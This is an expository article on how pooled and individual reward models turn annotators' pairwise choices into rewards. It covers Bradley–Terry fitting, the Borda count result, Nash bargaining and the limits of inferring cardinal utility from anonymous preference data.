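# Personalized and Latent-Variable Reward Models as Sources of Individual Utility Functions

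## Pairwise choices, reward models and cardinal utility

A reward model, usually a neural network, assigns each possible answer from an AI system a number meant to measure how much people prefer it. Developers train it on many choices in which a person, called an annotator, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Usually they fit a single pooled model to all the annotators' choices, without regard to who made them. An individual reward model gives a different reward function for each annotator. Many of these models rely on a latent variable, an unobserved vector or type label that represents an annotator's tastes and that an algorithm infers from the annotator's choices.

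The obvious use of an individual reward model is to tailor a chatbot's answers to its user, but such models could also help resolve disagreements about how an AI system should behave. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, has rules for selecting one outcome for people who disagree. These rules require a utility function for each person, which assigns a number to how good every outcome is for that person. Individual reward models could supply these functions if a choice between two answers reveals enough about the person who makes it.

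### From choices to a reward

Reward models are widely used because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to write down as a rule.

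*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) documents an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their disagreements reflect both carelessness and real differences in taste, and a reward model trained on the pooled rankings cannot separate the two.

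Many interfaces let annotators mark one answer as much better or only slightly better than the other, on scales of five or eight points. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. This discards most of the information about how strongly annotators preferred one answer. Meta used the strength of preference in training its Llama 2 models but dropped it for Llama 3, when the gains shrank with scale.

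In the last step the developer looks for the policy π, meaning the language model considered as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, with the highest value of

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(x, y) is the fitted reward of answer y to prompt x. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Adding 10 to every reward raises every policy's score by 10, so the best policy stays the same. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ. Developers therefore set the zero and the unit by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the rewards so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people picked the best of four answers, normalizes the rewards to mean 0 and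 variance 1. These are sensible engineering choices, but neither zero corresponds to an outcome that an annotator would recognize as neutral.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between choices and numbers is almost always the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, calling the numbers "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. With a consistency parameter β, it gives the probability that a person chooses option a over option b as

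P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If u(a) = 2, u(b) = 1 and β = 1, the person picks a with probability σ(1) = 0.73. With β = 3 the probability is 0.95, and with β = 0 it is 0.5. The formula follows if the person sees each option's utility with random noise from a Gumbel distribution added and picks whichever option looks better. In that case, β is the inverse of the size of the noise.

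For n choices in which the person picked aᵢ and passed over bᵢ, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(u, β) = Σᵢ log σ(β(u(aᵢ) − u(bᵢ))),

and fitting means finding the utilities that make it as large as possible. A reward model puts a neural network's output r(x, y) in the place of u, usually with β set to 1, and training minimizes the negative of the average term in this sum.

If someone picks a 73 times and b 27 times, the likelihood peaks where the predicted probability of a is 0.73. The fitted gap β(u(a) − u(b)) is then the log of the odds, log(73/27) ≈ 0.99. All the information about strength of preference therefore comes from the person's inconsistency. If they pick a 100 times out of 100, there is no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the gap widens. For a fixed set of options, the estimate is determinate up to an additive constant when the comparison graph is strongly connected,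 meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any option to any other, a condition set out in *ResponseRank* (2025). Where the condition fails, a statistician can get a unique solution by adding a penalty on large utilities, but the size of the gap then depends on the penalty as well as the person.

Preference strength is harder to infer with language models because almost every answer is a new text and an annotator rarely sees the same pair twice, which leaves no choice frequencies to count. The reward model has to treat similar answers as near-repetitions of one another and infer strong preferences from regularities across many different pairs.

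The model also rules out some preferences. Someone who tends to choose a over b, b over c, and c over a has no utility function of this form, because a's utility would have to be higher than b's, b's higher than c's, and c's higher than a's, which is impossible. Fang and colleagues point out that n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit them.

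### What one person's choices can identify

Even unlimited data from a person who fits the model perfectly would leave two things undetermined. The first is the zero of the scale. Only differences enter the formula, so u and u + 10 predict the same choices. With language models, this constant may vary from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. This variation doesn't change the differences between policies' averages, because every policy faces the same prompts and a bonus for all answers to one prompt raises every average by the same amount.

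Pairwise choices also leave the unit of utility undetermined, which is the bigger problem for reading the numbers as strength of preference. Suppose one annotator, Ana, has a utility gap of 1 between two answers and a consistency of 2, while another, Ben, has a gap of 2 and a consistency of 1. Each picks the better answer with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Ben cares twice as much as Ana but chooses less carefully, so we can't tell them apart from their choices at any sample size. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) states the general result that multiplying the utilities by any positive c and dividing the accuracy parameters by c leaves every outcome probability unchanged. The scale therefore has to be fixed from outside the data, which that paper does through the variance that the statistician assigns to the utilities beforehand.

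β can be compared between people if they share a reward function. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives each crowdworker s a competency βₛ between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for an ideal annotator, 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, and −1 for an adversary who reverses every preference. Because all the workers in this model share one list of rewards, we can infer from their choices that one worker's β is twice another's. The common unit remains open, and the algorithm fixes it by centring the rewards and giving them a root mean square of one. If each worker has their own reward function, β can no longer be compared, because the choices depend only on the product of each worker's consistency and utility. A worker whose product is close to zero may be a spammer or may simply not mind which answer wins.

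Extra information can resolve this ambiguity. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes a procedure in which people compare options that come with different payments. Because the planner knows the payments, it can estimate each person's β from their responses, and utility is then measured in money. This helps only where people can sensibly trade the options against cash, and it doesn't establish whether a dollar means as much to Ana as to Ben.

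### Ordinal and cardinal utility

An ordinal utility function represents only the order of a person's preferences. If a person likes C best, then B, then A, the utilities 0, 1, 10 for A, B, C represent that order as well as 0, 9, 10 do. In a cardinal utility function, ratios of differences are also meaningful, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. The two sets of utilities then describe different preferences, because B is barely better than A in the first and nearly as good as C in the second.

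Economists usually give that difference a meaning through gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, follows von Neumann and Morgenstern and imagines a Mr. Smith who may expect a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or a coin toss between the two. If Smith's preferences over such prospects are complete, transitive and continuous, and if he never minds swapping one part of a gamble for something equally good, then he has a utility function in which the value of a gamble is the average of its parts. The function is unique up to replacing u with au + b, where a is positive. Suppose that Smith finds B exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of C and otherwise A. Then

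p = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)),

so the ratio of differences is a probability that one can find out by asking him.

Bradley–Terry utilities have the same form. The unknown β and the additive constant cancel from a ratio of utility differences, so a person's choices determine the ratio if the model is right. But the ratio depends on the noise distribution the model assumes. If an annotator picks b over a 73% of the time and c over a 99% of the time, the log odds are 0.99 and 4.60, which makes c's lead over a 4.6 times b's. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older rival that uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, gives a ratio of 3.8 from the same percentages. Neither model guarantees that the annotator's choices between gambles would give the same ratio. The noise in someone's choices may be related to their willingness to take risks for a better outcome, but that is an empirical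 question.

Annotators may also lack stable utilities. Lambert notes that preferences drift over time and that the way an interface displays the options affects what people choose. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not account for either effect.

### The disagreement point and the Nash bargaining solution

Nash wanted utilities of this kind for a particular purpose. Two people can gain by cooperating, in more ways than one, and have to settle on a way. The outcome that holds if they reach no agreement is the disagreement point, d. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states the problem compactly: there is a set of feasible pairs of utilities, closed, bounded and convex, and one point in it for the status quo. The set is convex because the two can always agree to toss a coin between two agreements. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible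 outcome x that maximizes the product of the gains,

(u₁(x) − u₁(d)) · (u₂(x) − u₂(d)),

among outcomes that leave neither person worse off than d.

Nash derived the product of gains from conditions on a reasonable agreement. No other feasible outcome may be better for both people. Removing agreements they would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. If their positions are symmetrical, they must gain equally. Because each person's utility scale is arbitrary, we can rescale both so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) on its edge. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) in the square, and removing the points outside the original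 set does not change that choice.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 2 each to Bill and 4, 2, 1 and 2 to Jack. Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 10, 4 and 6 to Bill and 1, 1 and 2 to Jack. Bill's net gain is 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack's is 9 − 4 = 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56. Doubling all of Bill's numbers would double every product without changing which trade has the largest, so Nash's rule works with an arbitrary unit for each person.

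The Nash bargaining solution requires cardinal utilities. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a population in which half the people value three alternatives A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1/2 and 1. With the disagreement point at zero for both halves, the compromise B has a Nash product of 1/4, while A and C have products of zero. The paper considers only deterministic policies here, but if a coin toss between A and C were allowed, each half would expect 1/2 from it, and the toss would tie with B. If both halves valued B at 0.6, B would beat the toss by 0.36 to 0.25, and if they valued it at 0.4, B would lose by 0.16 to 0.25. Each person's ranking of A, B and C is the same in all three cases, so these rankings can't determine whether B or the toss has the higher product.

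The zero point of the reward scale also matters. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the values positive. The constant cancels out of every comparison, so choice data cannot determine it, yet they remark that a different constant may lead to a different policy. In a bargaining problem, the constant should come from the disagreement point, which annotators who compare chatbot answers have normally never had to judge.

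To serve as the utilities in Nash's product, fitted rewards must include a separate function for each principal, meaning each person or group whose interests the bargaining rule takes into account. Ratios of differences in that function must match the principal's real strength of preference, and somebody has to place the disagreement point on the same scale. A pooled reward model cannot supply these utilities, if only because it has a single function for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this function orders options by Borda count, an option's average probability of being preferred to the others.

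## What one model fitted to everyone computes

A pooled reward model gives each answer one score even when annotators disagree about it. Developers rarely decide how to weigh one annotator's wishes against another's, because the training loss already contains a rule for combining them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this rule is Borda count, and the proof needs only a short calculation.

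### The Borda count theorem

Take one prompt with m possible answers. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks answer i over answer j, with pᵢᵢ = 1/2. This probability averages over everyone in the population, whether they choose consistently or noisily. The Borda count of answer i is

Bᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The voting rule of the same name gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower, which produces the same order.

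Suppose that the developer samples pairs uniformly, has unlimited data and can set the reward rᵢ of each answer freely. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means minimizing the expected value of −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser), summed over all pairs, plus a penalty (κ/2) Σⱼ rⱼ² on large rewards. The penalty guarantees a unique solution, and κ can be zero if a finite solution exists without it. At the minimum the derivative with respect to each reward is zero:

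Σⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − pᵢⱼ] + κrᵢ = 0.

Each bracket is the gap between the win rate that the model predicts and the actual one. Moving the actual win rates to the other side gives

mBᵢ = Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + κrᵢ.

The right-hand side is the function G(t) = Σⱼ σ(t − rⱼ) + κt, evaluated at t = rᵢ. G is the same for every answer and increases with t, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count, which is the theorem.

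The equation also shows that, without the penalty, the fitted model reproduces every answer's average win rate, though not necessarily the win rate in any particular pair. An example from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how far the model's win rate for a pair can be from the actual one. Three groups of people have the following utilities, and everyone always picks the answer they like better.

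| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

Answer a has the highest mean utility and is chosen over each of the others 60% of the time. But b is chosen over c 90% of the time, so b has a higher average win rate than a. Solving the equations with κ = 0 gives rewards of about 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c. The fitted model therefore predicts that a is chosen over b 46% of the time instead of the true 60%, and a policy that maximizes the reward would always give answer b.

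In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), reward models inherit several defects from Borda count, including that it can fail to select a Condorcet winner. Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, which matters if they know how their choices will be used.

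### When the conditions fail

Real training meets none of the theorem's conditions exactly. With limited data, the model fits observed frequencies instead of the true probabilities, so it may rank answers with nearly equal Borda counts in the wrong order.

The assumption of uniform sampling is easier to relax. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from a distribution D, the same derivation works with a weighted Borda count, Σⱼ Dⱼpᵢⱼ, in which frequently sampled opponents count for more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the choices without a separate reward model. The result is exact only without the penalty, which has a larger effect on rarely sampled answers. If the developer matches answers in some other way, such as by pairing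 each answer with a slightly edited copy, each answer has its own set of opponents. The proof then fails because there is no longer a single function G for all answers.

The reward function is also more constrained than the theorem assumes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a network turns the prompt and answer into a vector and a final layer turns the vector into a reward. Two answers with the same vector must get the same reward, whatever their win rates. Training adjusts weights that many answers share, so it can't match each answer's average win rate separately. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues showing that when rewards are linear in such features, standard fitting procedures can violate natural requirements on a voting rule. For a full-size reward model, then, Borda count is an approximation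 whose accuracy depends on how well the network can tell answers apart.

### A strong minority and a mild majority

Suppose that 20% of people gain 10 units of utility if a chatbot gives one answer instead of another, while 80% lose 1, and that everyone's consistency β is 1. The mean gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. The pooled probability of choosing the first answer is

0.2 σ(10) + 0.8 σ(−1) ≈ 0.200 + 0.215 = 0.415,

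and the fitted difference in reward is log(0.415/0.585) ≈ −0.34. The reward model prefers the answer with the lower mean utility.

Raising the minority's gain from 10 to 1,000 would leave the pooled probability at 0.415, because the minority already picks its favourite almost every time and can't contribute more than its 20% share. Reducing the majority's loss from 1 to less than about 0.51, however, would make the fitted difference positive.

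Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes, so information about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students, is slightly inconvenient for most users and very valuable to a few. Most of the feedback favours other content, and the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. In a similar example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer has a lower mean reward than the alternative but a higher Borda count, 0.53 against 0.47.

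The outcome depends on how noisy the choices are. If everyone in the 20%/80% example had a consistency of 0.1, the pooled probability would be 0.2 σ(1) + 0.8 σ(−0.1) ≈ 0.526, and the reward model would give the higher reward to the answer with the higher mean utility. Dividing the fitted difference by 0.1 gives 1.05, close to the true mean of 1.2. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, so averaging the choice probabilities of very noisy annotators is almost the same as averaging their utilities. When annotators choose more consistently, their strongest preferences fall where the curve is nearly flat, so the strength of those preferences has little effect on the pooled probability.

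The example shows that the fitted number can stay the same while one group's stake grows a hundredfold. It doesn't show that the pooled result is unjust, because the mean of +1.2 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups, and choices alone can't establish that.

Pooling can also combine different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the labels reflect which answer is more helpful and half which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the combined model. The researchers had relabeled half of the data with GPT-3.5 so that the prompt wouldn't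 reveal the criterion, which makes the conflict sharper than in the original dataset.

### Borda count as an average of percentiles

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula that explains why intense preferences count for so little. For each person z, let F_z(v) be the share of answers whose utility to that person is below v, counting ties as half. This is the person's utility distribution function, and it turns a utility into a percentile. If everyone always picks the answer they like better, then

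Bᵢ = average over people z of F_z(u_z(i)),

where u_z(i) is the utility of answer i to person z. The proof only changes the order of two averages. Borda count takes each opponent in turn and asks what share of people prefer answer i to it. One can equally take each person in turn and ask what share of the opponents they like less than answer i.

Mean utility has the same form with u_z(i) in place of its percentile, but a percentile always lies between 0 and 1, however much is at stake. If a person's utilities roughly follow a normal curve, the distribution function is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Improving an answer from mediocre to good then adds much more to its Borda count than improving it from excellent to life-changing.

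In the table above, the largest group has utilities of 10, 3 and 2 for a, b and c, which convert to evenly spaced percentiles of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The gap between a and b was seven times the gap between b and c, but the conversion makes them equal. It therefore loses the relative sizes of the gaps, which a cardinal utility function is supposed to represent. The percentiles also depend on which answers are in the pool, so adding several bad answers changes them even if the person's tastes stay the same.

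Noise weakens the effect. A person with consistency β contributes the average over j of σ(β(u_z(i) − u_z(j))), a smoothed percentile between 0 and 1 that still reflects some differences in intensity.

This cap prevents a few people with extreme preferences from dictating the outcome, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such people could be dangerous. When choices are noise-free, the cap also avoids having to compare units of utility between people, since rescaling someone's utilities doesn't change their percentiles. But a developer who wants this kind of equality can choose it openly, and a bargaining rule such as Nash's needs the cardinal information that the cap removes.

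### When the pooled ranking matches mean utility

A person's utility for an answer can be written as the population mean plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by mean utility if the deviations are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer, provided that the difference between two deviations has a median of zero and a positive probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero. If one answer is better than another, meaning that its mean utility is higher, its utilities then follow the same distribution as the worse answer's, shifted upwards. The better answer therefore beats any third answer at least as often as the worse one does, and it beats the worse one more than half the time.

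The condition fails when some answers are more controversial than others. A synthetic test of the theorem used options numbered from 0 to 1. An option a below 0.8 has utility a for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, half the people get 2a and the other half get nothing, so the mean utility is still a. The percentile formula gives a Borda count of a + 0.1 below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 above it, so the count drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8 even though mean utility keeps rising. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count, so the options with the highest mean utility received about the same reward as options numbered around 0.4.

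Controversy of this kind is common on questions where a bargaining rule would be useful, but for everyday requests the discrepancy may be small. Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on simulated labels from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, even though the types were designed to disagree.

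### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The weighted Borda count depends on D, the distribution from which the developer samples answers. D doesn't reflect anyone's preferences, but it can determine which answer wins, and collecting more data doesn't remove this dependence.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. Answers 1, 2 and 3 are worth 6, 1 and 4 to the first type and 3, 9 and 4 to the second. Answer 2 has the highest mean reward, 5 against 4.5 for answer 1, but it beats answer 1 in only 50.2% of comparisons. Against answer 3, answer 1 wins 57.5% of the time and answer 2 only 52.0%, so answer 1's fitted reward rises relative to answer 2's as answer 3 appears in more comparisons. Raising answer 3's share of the samples from 2% to 4%, with the rest split equally between answers 1 and 2, is enough to make a single model fitted to both types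 rank answer 1 first.

In another of their examples, the option with the lowest mean reward wins. Three equally common types judge short, medium and long summaries. The first type values them at 0, 1 and 4, the second at 4, 1 and 0, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have a mean reward of 4/3, and medium ones have 1. The medium summary still wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, because two of the three types prefer it in each case. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this tendency to favor mediocre options helps explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average".

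The example is weaker than it looks, because a win rate of 50.3% corresponds to a fitted difference of about 0.013, which would barely change a policy that the KL penalty holds close to its starting point. The medium summary is also a bad outcome only by some standards. If zero is the disagreement point, its Nash product is 1, while the short and long summaries have products of zero because each gives two of the types zero utility. Nash's rule would therefore choose the medium summary from the three. The pooled model favours it too, but for reasons that have little to do with how strong the types' preferences are.

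To see how often sampling matters for real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated respondents' political leanings as types and inferred each type's rewards from the share of its members who chose each option. They searched for the smallest change to uniform sampling of the options that would alter the Borda ranking. Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 questions it could alter the top choice. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

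For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. Ranking the answers by average reward puts "not at all likely" first.

The survey evidence has limits. An option such as "not too likely" describes a respondent rather than benefiting them, so its inferred reward only restates how popular it was. The analysis also ignores disagreement within each political group. And Borda count matched the average reward on most questions, which Shirali and colleagues suggest may be because the groups often answered similarly. Still, the surveys show that ordinary disagreements are sometimes close enough that the ranking depends on how pairs are sampled.

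### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the worst-case loss in average utility. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency β. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

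The bounds depend on how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. Its slope at zero, as a function of the utility difference, is β/4. Its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1 is σ(β) − 1/2. The ratio of the two is

K = β / (4σ(β) − 2),

which is close to 1 for very noisy users and close to β/2 for very consistent ones. If users with the largest possible preference still pick the wrong option 1% of the time, then β ≈ 4.6 and K ≈ 2.34.

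With one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below K when there are many options. The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets utility 1 from a special option and 0 from the rest, while the majority gets a small utility from each of the other options and 0 from the special one. If β ≈ 4.6 and the majority's small utility is 0.01, a minority of about 2.3% makes every pairwise win rate exactly 50%. The special option then has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the average of 0.0098 for each of the others. All the options look alike in the data, so a method can only guess which one is special.

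Pooled reward models do worse than this minimum. When the policy can move freely, their distortion is greater than K and at most K², which is about 5.5 in the example. For large β, it is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum. The upper bound is K² because the Borda winner may lose to the best option head to head. Gölz and colleagues first show that the average option is at most K times as good as the Borda winner. They then use this to bound how much better the best option can be, which introduces the second factor of K.

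In practice the KL penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. In an example with three options, a, b and c, option c is very common in the comparisons but almost absent from the starting model's answers, so the policy can in effect choose only between a and b. The training data contain few direct comparisons of a with b, so their rewards depend mostly on how each fares against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give b a slightly better record against c than a has, even though a is better on average by an exponentially large factor. If the developer can also pair answers arbitrarily, the distortion has no upper limit.

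Gölz and colleagues apply their analysis to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so it doesn't sample pairs the way the milder bounds assume. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong, because the worst-case populations are artificial.

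A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum K with or without the limit on KL divergence. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of the comparisons. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, not the Nash bargaining solution. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the same guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups of users at once. Even such a guarantee would cover only each group's average utility, and bargaining between individuals requires more detail.

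### When pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model

If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, the population as a whole usually doesn't. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the exact condition. Pooled choices fit the model if and only if one can assign a positive number hᵢ to each answer such that

pᵢⱼ / pⱼᵢ = hᵢ / hⱼ

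for every pair that occurs in the data. The reward is then the logarithm of h. The condition implies that the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the three-answer table, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for a over b and 9 to 1 for b over c, so a should beat c with odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. It actually wins 60%.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a Bradley–Terry model will fit. If the chosen and rejected answers to a given prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, the choices follow the model exactly, and an answer's reward is the log of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones. Developers can meet this condition by taking the good answers from one generator and the bad answers from another. The reward then describes the two generators and need not correspond to anybody's utility.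 Editing a bad answer to produce the good one breaks the independence, so the model may fit poorly.

If the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its frequency in the data. The model therefore fits common pairs more accurately than rare ones, and the result depends on how the pairs were sampled.

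More data brings the fitted model nearer to the closest Bradley–Terry model, but can't remove the error that remains when no Bradley–Terry model fits the choice probabilities exactly. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on 16 synthetic items with two sets of choice probabilities. A Bradley–Terry model fitted the first set exactly, and the same model was the closest fit to the second. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 points for the second, even though the rewards had moved towards the same values in both cases.

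A large remaining error can therefore reveal that something is wrong with the single-utility assumption, but a good fit doesn't show that people agree. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two halves of a population rank A, B and C in opposite orders, and both value B midway between the other two. For every pair, one half's preference exactly cancels the other's, so all the pooled win rates are 50%. A Bradley–Terry model with equal rewards for A, B and C fits these choices perfectly, although only B gives something to everyone. A developer who breaks the tie at random may select A or C and leave half the people with nothing. With a separate reward function for each half, both Nash's rule and an egalitarian rule that maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off would pick B.

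The exact tie depends on B's value being midway between the extremes. If both halves valued B at 0.6, it would win 52.3% of its pooled comparisons at β = 1, and the reward model would rank it first. As people choose more consistently, B's win rate would rise to 54.5% at β = 3, then fall to 50.8% at β = 10 and to 50% if they never made mistakes.

A population completely indifferent between A, B and C would also produce win rates of 50% throughout. A divided population and an indifferent one can therefore produce identical pooled choices, even though the outcome matters a great deal to the first and not at all to the second. When each comparison comes from a new user, the data reveal only the average choice probability, as *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains, and no method can in general recover even mean utility from that.

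## Why choices must be linked to the person who made them

An anonymous dataset records which answer won each comparison but not who chose it. In the divided population described earlier, 20% of people gain 10 units of utility from answer a instead of b and 80% lose 1, so the mean gain is +1.2 and the pooled probability of choosing a is 0.415. The pooled probability is the same in a uniform population where everyone loses about 0.34 from a, but the mean gain is negative. If each comparison comes from a new person, datasets from the two populations look alike at any size, so no algorithm can tell which answer is better on average.

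### What anonymous choices cannot determine

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result using people who never make mistakes. Suppose answer b is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer a is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its mean utility is 1. In another, a is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, so its mean utility is −1. Each answer wins 50% of the time in both populations. An algorithm that always turns the same data into the same rewards must therefore misjudge which answer has the higher mean utility in at least one population, even with unlimited comparisons.

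Shirali and colleagues extend the result to noisy choices. They show that if the number of comparisons an algorithm needs may depend only on the mean rewards, no algorithm can reliably rank answers by mean reward better than by guessing. Their proof makes most of a population indifferent and strengthens the tastes of the rest to compensate. For example, if 1% of people have the original tastes at a hundred times the strength and the other 99% are indifferent, every answer keeps its mean utility, but 99% of the choices are random. If instead one person in a billion had tastes a billion times as strong, a dataset of ordinary size would very probably contain only random choices, whichever answer was better on average.

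When choices are pooled, the size of an average advantage is as uncertain as its direction. In another example from the same paper, an answer wins two thirds of its comparisons. If everyone has the same tastes, its mean advantage is 0.69. If half the people choose it 96.7% of the time and the other half 36.7%, the pooled win rate is the same but the mean advantage is 1.41. More extreme splits can make the mean advantage arbitrarily large.

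Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can measure even how much people disagree. An M-estimator is a method that minimizes a sum of losses with one term for each comparison, and most practical training methods have this form. With plenty of data, the sum depends on the population only through the average choice probability for each pair. That probability is the same in the divided and uniform populations, although the variance of the gain from a is 19.4 in the first and zero in the second.

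*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers annotators who would rather call a tie or abstain, but whose interface makes them pick an answer. A 50% win rate may then mean that half the annotators firmly prefer each answer, that they all have preferences too noisy to show, or that none of them wanted to choose. A developer should respond differently in each case, for instance by personalizing the answers in the first, averaging out the noise in the second and asking a better question in the third.

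One can still build a set of reward functions that reproduces the pooled choices. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small collection in which the share of functions favouring an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They don't try to reconstruct the real annotators, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same shares. For example, if every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, half the functions could rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half could rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The natural compromise is B in the first case and A in the second. Such a collection can supply varied chatbot policies, which is its purpose, but its members can't represent the parties to a bargain.

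Siththaranjan and colleagues swap parts of people's rankings in this way to prove that, among voting rules that award points by rank, Borda count is essentially the only one a developer can compute from pairwise shares alone. The others require each voter's whole ranking, which explains why Borda count keeps appearing.

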